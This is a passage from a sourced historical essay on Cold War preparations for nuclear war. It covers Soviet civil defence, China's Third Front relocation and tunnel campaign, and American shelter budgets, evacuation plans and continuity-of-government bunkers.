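The two columns are not strictly comparable. The later cost covers four parts of the programme and the earlier one only three, so much of the increase in rubles may come from including the fourth part. The dollar figures are high because American wages were much higher than Soviet ones. In rubles, the parts the CIA could cost came to less than 1 percent of Soviet defence spending in both years.

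The shelter programme also fell short of the CIA's 1978 forecast that it would cover 15 to 30 percent of city dwellers by 1985. The 1986 figure of 11.2 percent includes smaller towns, which had fewer places, but even in cities of 100,000 to a million people the share was only 9.3 percent. In cities of more than a million it was 16.9 percent. Construction was barely keeping up with urban growth, and the CIA predicted a national figure of 11.5 percent for 1994.

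Most of the lives saved would therefore have depended on evacuation. The plans covered up to 331 cities and 92 million people, and moving most of these people would have taken two or three days. In 1978 the CIA had no evidence that any large Soviet city had rehearsed an evacuation with real crowds. Ordinary citizens paid little attention to civil defence lectures and treated the exercises as a chance to socialise, though American analysts thought most would obey orders in a crisis.

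Estimates of how well Soviet civil defence would have worked varied widely. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compares two of them. The aircraft and missile maker Boeing calculated that an American attack would kill about 2 percent of the Soviet population, or five million people, if the Soviet Union fully carried out its evacuation plans and the evacuees built simple shelters. The US government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the United States could aim its reserve weapons at the evacuees and kill 70 to 85 million. The two organisations disagreed about Soviet shelter-building and transport, but mainly about whether the United States would try to kill as many people as possible.

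### Did the shelters show a belief in victory?

Some Americans took the Soviet civil defence programme as proof that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and there was evidence for this. Soviet military writers treated civil defence as part of strategy, and the CIA concluded in 1978 that the programme's aims included leaving the country in a stronger position than its enemies after a war. According to the 1986 memorandum, the Soviets believed the programme gave them an advantage over the United States. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, seeing no sign that the Soviets thought civil defence added more than marginally to their strength or could make the outcome of a war satisfactory.

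*The Effects of Nuclear War* points out that nobody in the West knew how effective Soviet leaders thought their shelters were. What they built gives only limited support to the idea that they expected to win. Protecting the leadership is weak evidence, because a government would do that whether it hoped for victory or only for survival. Industrial planning is more revealing. A country that meant to win would need an economy afterwards, yet Soviet planners kept putting new plants next to old ones and filled the open ground at fuel depots with more storage tanks. The civil defence programme looks more like a precaution on which the government was willing to spend a modest amount.

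These figures also allow a rough test of the moral hazard objection. If full preparation cut casualties from 162 million to 30 million, civil defence would have reduced expected casualties unless it made war more than five times as likely. The CIA judged in 1978 that civil defence would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. On those numbers, the objection looks weak for shelters built slowly in peacetime.

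That argument is much stronger for evacuation, because emptying 331 cities during a crisis would have looked to Washington like preparation for a first strike. According to the 1986 memorandum, Soviet leaders would probably have held back unless convinced that an attack was likely, partly for fear of provoking one. The memorandum suggests they might have tried to move some people quietly, for instance by sending children out of the cities as if to summer camp.

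## China's Third Front and the tunnels, 1964 to 1980

China went much further than the Soviet Union, which spent a modest amount on civil defence and kept building new plants next to old ones. Between 1964 and 1980, close to 40 percent of China's spending on capital construction, meaning new factories, mines and railways, went to a largely mountainous region deep inland. The Communist Party called this secret programme the Third Front, and planned to fall back on the region if the United States or the Soviet Union attacked. Over the same years, Beijing and other big cities dug shelters under their streets.

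The programme began with a military survey. In April 1964 the War Department of the General Staff (1964) reported that 14 cities of more than a million people held about 60 percent of China's civil machinery industry, 50 percent of its chemical industry and 52 percent of its defence industry. Most of the cities were near the coast, within easy reach of bombers. The country had no effective plans for evacuating them, keeping production going or dealing with fallout.

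In *Mao's Third Front*, Meyskens summarises this as most of Chinese industry, which is slightly broader than the three branches the officers counted. The officers asked only for a committee to study "practical and feasible measures" that the economy could afford.

### Mao's plan and his colleagues' doubts

In May 1964 Mao told the State Planning Commission that in the nuclear age China needed a rear area and had to be ready to go to the mountains, as the party had done in its wars against Japan and the Chinese Nationalists. He divided the country into three fronts. The First was the coast and the northwest, the Second lay behind the coast, and the Third was in the southwest. Planners later extended the Third Front north as the Soviet Union came to seem the greater danger. Mao also wanted every province to have its own small arms industry and every county to have a militia.

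Meyskens explained in an interview with Galway, *From Mao's Third Front to Xi's Belt and Road Initiative*, that China had no navy or air force capable of stopping an American or Soviet attack. It first tested an atomic bomb in 1964, but could not hit Moscow until 1971 or the east coast of the United States until 1981. Since it could not deter an attack, it planned to let the invaders in and wear them down in a long guerrilla war. For that it needed steel, weapons and railways in places an enemy would struggle to reach.

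Mao's colleagues Deng Xiaoping, Liu Shaoqi (the head of state) and Li Fuchun (who ran the Planning Commission) were still repairing the damage from the Great Leap Forward, the industrial drive of 1958 to 1960 that led to a famine and killed around 30 million people. Their draft of the next five-year plan concentrated on farming and consumer goods. According to Naughton's *The Third Front*, it gave 70 percent of investment to the coast, 20 percent to inland regions and 10 percent to areas in between. The three men gave Mao's idea only partial support and kept pressing for their own plan.

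Chinese leaders changed their minds in August 1964, when they began to fear a war with the United States. The US Congress had just authorised President Johnson to use force after a reported clash between American and North Vietnamese ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. On 12 August Mao (1964), in *Mao Zedong's Comments on the War Department's April 25 Report*, called the officers' report excellent and asked for it to be carried out gradually. The same day Premier Zhou Enlai approved a steelworks, coal mines and three railways in the southwest.

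A week later, *Report on How Our Country's Economic Construction Should Prepare Itself* (Li, Bo and Luo, 1964) proposed a ban on new projects in the 15 largest cities. Ministries would move existing plants and leading universities inland, or split them in two and move half. New projects everywhere would have to be dispersed, hidden and close to mountains. The first signatory was Li Fuchun, who had been one of the doubters.

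In December 1964 Mao accused Li, Liu and Deng of sidelining him. The next month he called Liu a revisionist like Khrushchev and gave the five-year plan to a new committee that included none of the three.

### Fear of war or a weapon against rivals?

Chen Donglin, a Chinese historian of the Third Front, argues that China's leaders were deciding "how to handle the small possibility of war", and that ignoring it would have meant gambling with the nation's fate. This is close to an expected-loss argument. If Chen is right, the Third Front is one of the clearest cases of a government devoting a large part of its resources to preparing for a catastrophe it considered unlikely.

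Meyskens points out that Chen cites no archival document for this claim. Chen does document meetings in which Mao and other leaders disagreed about the economy, whether China needed the Third Front, and how big it should be. Meyskens uses these records and more recently published documents to argue that Mao exploited international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance. In the months after his first proposal, Mao alternated between pressing for the Third Front and warning that Soviet-style revisionism could take hold in China. Supporting the programme became a test of loyalty. Meyskens told Galway that Mao was trying to regain control of policy, and that the result was in a sense a second Great Leap.

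The meeting records are better evidence of how Mao won the argument than of what he believed, because even a leader who sincerely feared a war would have pressured reluctant colleagues. By Meyskens's own account, Mao's colleagues gave in only when the United States stepped up its involvement in Vietnam, so the foreign threat seems to have persuaded them when Mao alone could not. His harshest attacks on them came months after they had agreed.

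There is also some evidence that the idea was older than the quarrel over the five-year plan. Naughton cites a 1987 lecture by the party historian Hu Hua, who said that Lin Biao, the defence minister, had proposed the strategy in an earlier speech because of a threat to Shanghai. Naughton dates Lin's choice of a rear area for the city to 1961. This account is second-hand, because Lin's speech has never been published.

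Lüthi (2020), in *Mao's Secret Factories in Cold War China*, thinks Mao was motivated both by dislike of Liu and Deng's economic policies and by a genuine fear of war that owed much to his ideology. This seems the most likely explanation. It would also help explain the programme's size, which is hard to justify by a small chance of war alone.

### What it cost

About 15 million people worked on the Third Front. Kendall and Meyskens estimate in *Afterlives of the Third Front* that four million were urban workers whom the state relocated and 11 million were rural residents who worked temporarily on construction. The government moved nearly 400 state enterprises out of coastal cities. In *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, Meyskens (2015) counts more than 1,000 industrial projects and over 8,000 kilometres of new railway.

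Accounts of the Third Front's total cost differ by a factor of ten. Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion yuan, and others give 205 billion. The larger figure is almost certainly right. Meyskens also writes that the Third Front cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap combined, and that it took nearly 40 percent of national capital construction for 17 years. If 20.5 billion yuan had been 39 percent of the total, the whole country would have invested about 53 billion yuan in those 17 years, or 3 billion a year. That is less than 2 percent of China's 1965 output of about 172 billion yuan, and far too little for a country in an industrial drive. With 205 billion, the yearly figure is a more believable 31 billion.

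In *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, Naughton recalls reading a Chinese economist in 1982 who complained that the country had wasted 100 billion yuan on the Third Front. The country could not have wasted that much if the whole programme had cost only 20.5 billion. The 20.5 billion figure may be a conversion error, since Chinese statistics count large sums in units of 100 million.

Even the 205 billion yuan figure overstates the extra cost of preparing for war, because it appears to cover all capital construction in the Third Front provinces, some of which would have happened anyway. The original five-year plan had set aside 20 percent of investment for inland regions. If both figures cover the same regions, which is uncertain, the Third Front roughly doubled their share and diverted about 100 billion yuan to them.

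### Building in a hurry

Planners took the rules about sites seriously. They first chose a place in western Hunan, near both mountains and a railway, for the Second Automobile Works, one of the largest projects. The search team then worried that the valleys there were not steep enough, and the factory went to Shiyan, in Hubei (Fan and Zou 2017, *Industrialization from Scratch*).

Railway construction came in two bursts, from 1964 to 1966 and from 1969 to 1971. Mao kept pushing for tighter deadlines. He said he could not sleep peacefully without the Third Front, and the remark soon became a slogan at the construction sites. High-ranking officials competed for scarce resources by promising extremely fast construction, and some encouraged surveying, planning and building all at the same time. Mao and Zhou repeatedly had to restrain these officials.

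Many projects were years late and several times over budget. Building the railway from Chengdu to Kunming killed 2,100 workers, and crews had to rebuild many parts of it because of design errors. When engineers later modernised it, they abandoned about a quarter of the original route. One bearing factory had contaminated water, so lorries had to bring in drinking water. In 1985 the steelworks at Jiuquan, in the northwest, produced 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel.

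The rush to build gave China little protection while its leaders were most afraid. Workers had finished only one major railway before 1970, and more than half of the main lines did not open until after 1973. In a war during the 1960s, many of the new plants would have been unfinished or hard to reach. Meyskens partly defends the rush, arguing that the leaders may have wanted railways quickly, even poor ones, and that China had made good use of low-quality track in the Korean War.

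### The 1969 war scare and the tunnels

The second burst of building coincided with a crisis with the Soviet Union. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao Island, in a border river, and there were more clashes that summer. By late summer, according to Lüthi, Chinese leaders were convinced that a major Soviet attack was imminent. He attributes this to shrewd Soviet psychological warfare and to China's isolation during the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao had started in 1966. Soviet negotiators were due in Beijing in October, and Chinese leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. Most of the leaders left the capital for other parts of the country, but no attack came.

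The Third Front was mainly a way to protect industry, and the government relied on shelters to protect the people who would stay in the cities. In January 1965, Mao called for Beijing and other big cities to build underground shelters large enough for their populations, as well as for factories and transport. The government expanded this work in 1968 and 1969, when tension with the Soviet Union peaked. The campaign's best-known slogan was "dig tunnels deep, store grain everywhere, and never seek hegemony."

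The leaders also planned their own escape route. Meyskens found documents in Beijing's city archive showing that the designers of the capital's first subway planned a passage from government headquarters to the line. They extended the line into the mountains west of the city, where a new railway running south began. Senior officials could have left Beijing underground and continued south by train, but workers did not finish the first stretch of that railway until 1972.

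Some of the city shelters reopened in the 1990s as commercial areas. Since then, most have closed or made way for new buildings.

### Which regions gained

In his 1988 article, Naughton judged that the Third Front had done more far-reaching harm to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution had. The Third Front used scarce money, machinery and skilled workers in places where they produced much less than they would have on the coast. He wrote in 2024 that many of the plants had produced nothing and many others had made tiny batches, more or less by hand.

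Naughton adds that the Third Front never brought any concrete military benefit. This is a weaker criticism, because nobody can observe the military benefit of a precaution against a war that does not happen. The unfinished railways are better evidence that the Third Front would have worked badly in a war.

Meyskens replies that the party was trying to defend the country, not to maximise output. That is true, but a defence programme still has to be compared with other ways of defending it. He also told Galway that he had found no sign of leaders discussing a lighter version that would have kept up investment on the coast. He means this as an answer to Naughton, who thought such alternatives existed, but it seems more damaging to the planners than to Naughton, because they committed a large part of the country's investment without considering a smaller programme.

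The inland regions did gain something. The effect of such investment is normally hard to measure because governments tend to build where they expect growth. Fan and Zou got around this by using the Third Front's unusual rules for choosing sites. Planners wanted rugged land near existing railways. Once Fan and Zou allowed for those two features, investment within the region had no clear link to how developed a place had been beforehand, so they could compare places that received many plants with similar places that received few.

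Places with more plants did better two decades after the programme ended. For every extra percentage point of local workers employed in large and medium-sized plants in 1985, the share working in private manufacturing in 2004 was 2.1 points higher, a large increase compared with the average share of 2.7 percent. Private firms in those places were also about 10 percent more productive, and manufacturing wages were about 3 percent higher. Most of the new factory workers came from the surrounding countryside rather than other regions.

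The Third Front was probably a net economic loss for China as a whole. Fan and Zou found that factories helped the surrounding economy about as much in poor areas as in richer ones, so building them in poor areas brought no extra benefit to offset the region's lower productivity. In the published version of their paper, *Industrialization from scratch* (2021), they conclude that the programme reduced regional inequality but "likely hurt the aggregate efficiency". Lüthi reports Meyskens's estimate that about half of the projects were economically viable.

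### What became of the factories

Tension with the United States eased during the 1970s, and under Deng the government stopped planning the economy around a major war. It moved investment back to the coast and told Third Front factories to support themselves. Many could not support themselves in remote valleys and moved to cities. The Second Automobile Works eventually moved to Wuhan, where it formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers, beginning with Peugeot. Electronics firms from a military complex in Guizhou opened branches in Shenzhen, the new economic zone next to Hong Kong, and later shifted much of their work there.

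The government was trying to keep scarce skills together. Many of the Third Front's workers had been among the best in the country, and some had competed to go. The army's engineering corps had built much of the Third Front, and 20,000 of its members moved to Shenzhen between 1979 and 1982. Some prospered there, but most never reached the middle class.

### Haste, secrecy and the ban on dissent

Some of the cost came from the strategy itself. Factories scattered among mountain valleys would have been expensive to build and supply even with careful planning and open debate.

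Haste made the Third Front projects even more expensive, and it was hard to justify. If the chance of war was 1 percent a year, spending two more years on surveys and designs would have added only about 2 percentage points to the risk of a war before a railway was ready. Building a line badly and then repairing it could easily take as long as building it carefully. If war was only months away, as the leaders believed in 1969, leaving the capital made far more sense than starting a steelworks that would take years to finish.

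The effect of secrecy is hard to judge. It hid the Third Front from the Chinese public better than from the United States, whose spy planes and satellites photographed the new factories, railways and towns. But Meyskens has found no proof that American analysts realised these all belonged to one programme. The phrase "Third Front construction" first appeared in the People's Daily, the party newspaper, in January 1978. Economists began to criticise the costs in print only around 1979, after the state had spent most of the money.

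The ban on dissent probably did more damage than secrecy. Anyone who suggested a different policy risked being denounced as a traitor who preferred American or Soviet methods, and party members who refused to move inland could lose their jobs. Some disagreement survived among the top leaders, and it seems to have helped. Deng, Liu and others remembered the famine and insisted that the programme must not take so much from the countryside that people went hungry. Liu kept warning of another Great Leap after construction had started. The Third Front wasted a great deal, but it did not cause another famine. Deng and Liu lost power in the Cultural Revolution, so neither could object when the second burst of building began in 1969.

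Chinese museums and television documentaries now celebrate the Third Front, but Naughton says that discussing whether it was worth the cost is still taboo. In July 2024 the party leadership resolved to "develop China's strategic hinterland" and prepare backup plans for key industries. According to the South China Morning Post, people have unofficially called this the "new third front".

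## American civil defence and the protection of the government

The United States also spent decades preparing for nuclear war, but its government could not order people into the mountains or make them dig tunnels. Congress had to approve the money each year for anything the government built for the public. From 1951 to the 1980s, presidents of both parties asked for money to shelter or evacuate the population, but Congress usually gave them a fraction of it. Meanwhile, the government built bunkers for its own leaders with much less argument, and it still runs some of them.

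### The first requests

President Truman left civil defence to the states until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and the Korean War began the next year. When China entered the war in November 1950, some officials in Washington feared that Korea was a diversion before an attack on Europe, or even on the United States. Truman set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration, and Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act. The Act made states and cities mainly responsible for civil defence, while the new agency would plan, train people and pay half the cost of supplies and equipment.

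*American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985) strongly criticises the founders of the federal civil defence agency for their handling of its first budget, although Blanchard was a federal civil defence planner who believed in the work. They asked for $403 million, including $250 million for shelters, but could not tell Congress what the shelter money would buy or how many lives it would save. The agency's director, Millard Caldwell, also said offhand that complete protection would cost $300 billion. Nobody intended to ask for that much, but for years opponents used the figure to argue that spending a few million would be pointless. By March 1951 the war in Korea was stabilising, and Congress approved only $31.75 million.

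Truman asked for $535 million that June. In a letter (Truman Library, 1951), he conceded that nothing could give complete protection against an atomic attack, but said the country could do a great deal to reduce the deaths. According to TIME's *Civil Defense*, Clarence Cannon, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, greeted the request "with a hoot".

Without money for shelters, the agency taught people to protect themselves. In 1952 it sent three convoys of lorries around the country with films and models of an atomic attack, and 1.1 million people came to see them. Oakes (1993) argues in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* that such campaigns were really meant to keep Americans willing to risk a nuclear war. The threat to retaliate depended on public support, which people would give only if they thought they could survive such a war. Officials therefore described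 an attack as a set of manageable jobs for trained volunteers.

Civil defence plans also failed to keep up with changes in the bombs. After the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon in 1953, Caldwell's successor, Val Peterson, decided that the cities were doomed and people would have to leave them. In March 1954 an American test showed that fallout, the radioactive dust from an explosion near the ground, could kill people across thousands of square miles, so the evacuees would need shelter too. One plan was to dig trenches along the highways and cover them with tar paper. During Eisenhower's second term the agency changed course again and proposed a national shelter system costing $32 billion.

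### The Gaither report

In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed a panel to examine the shelter proposal. Its first director was H. Rowan Gaither, and its report became known as the Gaither report. The panel widened its task to cover the country's whole defence and finished on 7 November, a month after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. The report stayed secret until 1973. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints it with a sceptical foreword.

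The panel's first priority was to protect American bombers from surprise attack and build more missiles, at a cost of $19 billion over five years. It gave shelters a somewhat lower priority. It estimated their effect by assuming that 2,500 megatons of Soviet weapons hit a mix of cities and military bases. Without protection, about half of all Americans would be casualties. Fallout shelters for everyone would cost about $25 billion and save nearly half of those people.

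Another $20 to $30 billion for shelters strong enough to resist blast could cut casualties to about 10 percent of the population. But people would have to be inside them before the bombs went off, whereas survivors of the blast would have one to five hours to get away from fallout. The panel recommended building fallout shelters but only researching blast shelters.

The panel expected a population of 200 million by 1966, so the shelters would prevent nearly 50 million casualties in a war. It did not multiply this figure by the chance of a war. If that chance was 1 percent a year and the shelters lasted twenty years, the country had about an 18 percent chance of needing them. In expectation, they would prevent roughly 9 million casualties, at about $2,750 each. The shelters' $25 billion cost is $229 billion in 2020 dollars, according to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College,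 or about $25,000 per casualty prevented. Even if the chance of war was 0.1 percent a year, the cost per casualty prevented would be about $230,000. American regulators today often accept costs of several million dollars to prevent one death.

By this measure the shelters were a bargain, provided the panel was right about how many people they would save and building them did not make war more likely. Minutes of the National Security Council show that Eisenhower's advisers argued about both points, among others, in January 1958. Leo Hoegh, who had taken over the civil defence agency, wanted the shelters and said they would cost about $125 a person, as much as a year's car insurance.

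Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that the country would be better off with shelters if someone could create them with a wave of the hand. But he thought building them would weaken Americans' readiness to strike back, take money from foreign aid and strain relations with allies who could not afford their own. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, added that a large programme might tempt the Soviet Union to attack before it was complete.

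Other objections were about money and votes. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, pointed out that people in cities paid most of the taxes and would get no protection from blast. Vice President Nixon expected Congress to turn the programme into "a fantastic boondoggle". Budget officials calculated that the government could pay for the panel's highest priorities and still run a surplus, but that adding shelters would leave a deficit of $19 billion over five years. Eisenhower said that anyone who talked about saving 50 million people was talking about the complete destruction of the United States, and he did not adopt the programme.

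Dulles's fear is compatible with Oakes's view that civil defence was supposed to strengthen the public's nerve, because they were talking about different measures. A travelling exhibition and a leaflet might reassure people cheaply, but years of digging shelters in every town would remind them that their government expected an attack.

Some members of the panel also had doubts. One of them, Spurgeon Keeney, recalls in The National Interest's *America's Nuclear War Survival Plan if Russia Attacked* (2018) that he concluded shelters could save lives but not the society, and that the plan "seemed to lead to a garrison state". The panel also warned that the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in long-range missiles, but according to the 1976 foreword, the Soviets probably had fewer than a dozen ready for use. That mistake weakens the panel's case for acting quickly more than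 its case for shelters, which would have been useful in any large nuclear war over the next few decades.

### Kennedy's shelters

John F. Kennedy was more interested in civil defence. In May 1961 he told Congress that it could not deter an attack, but that a war might start through madness, miscalculation or accident. He called civil defence "insurance which we could never forgive ourselves for foregoing". On 25 July, during a crisis with the Soviet Union over Berlin, he appealed to the public on television. He requested $207.6 million, and for the first time since 1945 Congress granted a civil defence request in full. The money paid for a survey to find existing buildings that could keep out fallout, and for signs, food and water.

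The speech did not make clear what families should do for themselves, and many people started asking about garden shelters. In September the House Committee on Government Operations (1961) noted that members of Congress and civil defence offices were receiving many enquiries. The professors' letters against shelters, mentioned earlier, came that autumn. Kennedy disliked the uproar and said little in public about civil defence afterwards.

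By early 1962 public concern had fallen almost to its level before the Berlin crisis. Kennedy wanted $695 million, partly to pay schools, hospitals and similar institutions to build public shelters. Congress did not authorise these payments, and it cut the rest of the request to about half of the previous year's funding. Albert Thomas, a Texas Democrat whose House subcommittee controlled the money, thought shelters were useless. He liked to quote a mayor of Hamburg who had told him that the safest place in an air raid was outdoors. He also saw no need to stockpile medicine, because the country had corner drugstores.

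The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 revived the plan. A House subcommittee under Edward Hébert, a Louisiana Democrat, began hearings in May 1963. Hébert opposed the plan at first and called one hostile witness after another, but he and his colleagues changed their minds, and the House passed the shelter bill that September. A month later the subcommittee led by Thomas, who said "We're not building any fallout shelters, period," cut Kennedy's request by three-quarters.

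Senator Henry Jackson, another Democrat, held the last hearings. He told Steuart Pittman, the head of civil defence, that he would not go ahead without a sign that President Johnson wanted the bill. Pittman spent the committee's final meeting in March 1964 telephoning the White House from outside the room, but no sign came, so Jackson shelved the bill. Pittman resigned within days, and nobody revived the plan.

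By the time of Kennedy's death, surveyors had found 110 million shelter spaces. Owners had agreed to the use of 70 million, and officials had stocked 14 million, enough for about 7 percent of the population. Each of the two crises had produced support in Congress, or in one chamber of it, for less than a year. That was about long enough to mark basements, but building new shelters would have required several years of steady appropriations.

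Blanchard's figures show how the later requests fared. The sums are in the dollars of each year.

| Budget | President | Request | Appropriation | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1951 | Truman | $403 million | $31.75 million | 8% |
| Fiscal 1962, extra request | Kennedy | $207.6 million | $207.6 million | 100% |
| Fiscal 1964 | Kennedy | $346.9 million | $87.8 million (House subcommittee) | 25% |
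| Fiscal 1965 | Johnson | $358 million | $105.2 million | 29% |
| Johnson's last year | Johnson | $77.3 million | $60.5 million | 78% |
| Fiscal 1977 | Ford | $76 million | $87 million | 114% |
| Fiscal 1983 | Reagan | $252 million | $147.8 million | 59% |
| Fiscal 1984 | Reagan | $253 million | $169 million | 67% |

Congress granted a larger share of the civil defence funding presidents requested in the late 1960s and 1970s, mainly because they asked for so little. The Vietnam War was expensive, and military thinking had turned against protecting the population. Under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, neither side would attack as long as each could destroy the other. A country that protected its people too well would upset that balance. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences was based on the same reasoning.

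### Evacuating the cities

In 1975 Ford's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered plans for "crisis relocation", which meant moving people out of likely target areas when war seemed close. This was much cheaper than building shelters, and he also wanted to be able to respond if the Soviet Union emptied its own cities to put pressure on the United States. By then, conservatives who favoured a stronger defence were describing Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as a danger in themselves. President Carter adopted a policy in 1978 that included evacuation, but he set no date for completing it and asked for hardly any extra money.

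Ronald Reagan set a deadline of 1989 and proposed spending about $4.2 billion over seven years. Critics said he was preparing to fight a nuclear war and trying to make the idea acceptable to Americans. The House Appropriations Committee said it supported more civil defence but did not believe the evacuation plan would work. Some local governments, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, refused to take part, and the campaign for a nuclear freeze took up the issue. The first year's budget grew by about 6 percent after inflation instead of the 70 percent Reagan had wanted.

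The best case for evacuation came from a study for the Carter administration. The National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* estimated how many Americans would survive the immediate effects of a massive Soviet attack in the mid-1980s. If people stayed where they were and had protection only from fallout, 35 to 65 percent would survive. If there was about a week's warning and 80 percent of the people in urban and industrial target areas left, 60 to 90 percent would survive, an increase of 25 percentage points, or about 55 million people.

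An obvious objection to evacuation is that the Soviet Union could aim at the evacuees. The study estimated that 50 to 70 percent of people would survive in that case, compared with 25 to 40 percent if the Soviet Union aimed at people who had stayed at home. Evacuation would therefore save many lives whichever targets the Soviet Union chose. But if evacuation led the Soviet Union to aim at people instead of factories and bases, the gain would shrink to between 5 and 15 percentage points.

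Critics also doubted that surviving the first weeks would matter much. The study expected the attack to destroy 70 to 90 percent of the industrial targets, and the officials who wrote it disagreed about whether a large number of survivors would help the country recover or use up its stocks of food and medicine. Some thought the whole idea would mislead leaders into thinking they could limit the damage, which is the moral hazard objection again.

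The weakest assumption was probably that there would be enough warning. According to the same study, the existing programme would need about a year of intense preparation during a crisis to become fully effective, but the Cuban crisis had lasted less than two weeks. Reagan's money was supposed to close that gap by completing the plans in advance. Even so, a president would have had to order tens of millions of people to leave their homes about a week before a war that might not happen.

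### Was it a dispute between parties?

Civil defence had supporters and opponents in both parties, and sometimes within the same administration. Cannon and Thomas, both Democrats, blocked civil defence money under Truman and Kennedy, presidents of their own party. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, demanded a national shelter system throughout the Eisenhower years. The most prominent Republican advocate was Nelson Rockefeller, whose study group called in 1958 for civil defence to be part of the country's overall strategy. As governor of New York he tried to make home shelters compulsory, but the legislature refused. Eisenhower and most of his cabinet thought such schemes unwise.

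Support for Reagan's first request did not follow party lines. The Armed Services Committee in the Democratic-controlled House approved all the money he wanted, while its counterpart in the Republican-controlled Senate approved only $144 million. Two years earlier, Ike Skelton, a Democrat, and Donald Mitchell, a Republican, had together led the effort to write Carter's policy into law.

A politician's job predicted support for civil defence better than party did. Members of Congress who supervised the armed forces often came to support it after long hearings. Those who had to balance the budget, in Congress or in the White House, rarely did. Ford's defence secretary proposed $124 million for fiscal 1977, but the budget office demanded a deep cut, and the administration asked Congress for $76 million. Reagan's budget office approved $119.1 million for fiscal 1986, down from $181 million, according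 to a protest in the Los Angeles Times, *Proposed 40% Reduction in Civil Defense Budget* (1985). Those figures amount to a cut of about a third, rather than the 40% in the title.

The dispute still had an ideological side, which grew. Most of the witnesses against shelters in 1963 came from peace and religious groups, and by 1982 liberals were attacking evacuation because they saw it as part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war. But these critics had little to do with the largest cuts, which committee chairmen made in 1951 and 1963 because they thought the programmes wasteful.

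Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history written for the federal government, concludes that three decades of effort had produced only a marginal programme. He mostly blames the indifference of presidents and Congress. This explanation is fair but incomplete. The civil defence agency also changed its plan every few years and often could not explain it, which gave indifferent committee chairmen who wanted to cut budgets plenty of reasons to refuse funding.

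### Bunkers for the leaders

Continuity of government means the plans and sites that keep a state's leadership working after an attack. Oakes points out that it rested on a different principle from civil defence. Officials told families to protect themselves, but the state would protect its essential people and agencies at public expense.

In the 1950s the military built a backup Pentagon inside Raven Rock, a mountain in southern Pennsylvania, and civilian officials got a bunker at Mount Weather in Virginia. Around 1960 the government built another for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, and disguised the work as a hotel extension. Staff kept the bunker ready for thirty years. The government gave it up after the Washington Post revealed it in 1992, because its main protection had been its secret location.

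The plans also settled who would take over. The law already set an order of succession to the presidency, from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and agencies drew up similar lists for their own senior posts. When the president addresses Congress, one cabinet member stays away so that a single attack cannot kill everyone on the list.

The Reagan administration worried that a Soviet strike could kill most of the president's successors within minutes. In secret exercises during the 1980s, it sent teams to different sites around the country. Each team included a cabinet member who could act as president and an experienced official to serve as chief of staff. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then running a drug company, took part.

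On 11 September 2001 Cheney was vice president and Rumsfeld secretary of defence. After hijackers armed with knives flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the government put parts of the continuity plan into effect. Helicopters took leaders of Congress to Mount Weather, and for months afterwards senior officials took turns living at secret sites outside Washington. This was the first real use of a system that planners had designed for a Soviet missile attack.

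The programme lasted partly because it was small. The Carter-era study gives yearly costs for several levels of civil defence. At the existing level, continuity of government apparently took $35 million of the $140 million in federal civil defence spending. In the most ambitious plan, protecting the public would cost $13 billion a year, but continuity would cost only $88 million. A country can protect all its leaders for less than it would cost to protect a medium-sized city. The figures may leave out classified military sites, but even several times these amounts would be a small part of the defence budget.

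Secrecy protected the government's bunker programme from the arguments that ended the public shelter plans, since nobody had to persuade a sceptical public that it would work or was fair. Thomas could mock public shelters at a hearing, but few members of Congress knew about the Greenbrier bunker. Most of the people who knew about the bunkers had places reserved in them, and they also controlled the money.

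Protecting a few leaders also supported deterrence, because retaliation is a threat only if somebody survives to order it. This was true even under mutual assured destruction, a doctrine in which protecting everyone else was considered a problem. An official could therefore support bunkers for leaders and oppose shelters for the public without being inconsistent.

The programme survived, but that does not prove it would have worked. The Gaither panel called the plans for relocating officials unrealistic. Twenty years later, the Carter-era study estimated that fewer than 40 percent of American leaders would survive a massive attack uninjured, even if the Soviet Union did not target their emergency centres. Public hearings might have exposed such weaknesses sooner.

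### From nuclear attack to all hazards

Civil defence for the public survived by taking on natural disasters. In the early 1970s, when there was little money for nuclear war preparations, its director, John Davis, encouraged local offices to prepare for floods and storms too. This gave mayors and governors a reason to defend the budget. They already valued the federal money, and many had written to the Senate in 1968, worried that the law authorising some of it would expire (U.S. Senate, 1968). But Blanchard says many local directors soon lost all interest in preparing for nuclear attack, and federal officials did little to check how they spent the money.

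In 1979 Carter merged five agencies into the Federal Emergency Management Agency, or FEMA. After Congress cut Reagan's first request for civil defence funding, FEMA adopted an "all-hazards" approach. Warning systems and emergency hospitals are useful whether the danger is a tornado, a chemical spill or a bomb, so FEMA would build up those common functions first and then add what each danger required. The chairmen of two House subcommittees suspected that FEMA had only renamed its existing programmes.

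FEMA's leaders still wanted cities to prepare for war. In 1986 its director, Julius Becton, told the states to give civil defence the same priority as their other emergency programmes or lose federal money, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. This requirement became harder to insist on after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 Congress repealed the Federal Civil Defense Act and moved what was left of it into the general law on disasters.

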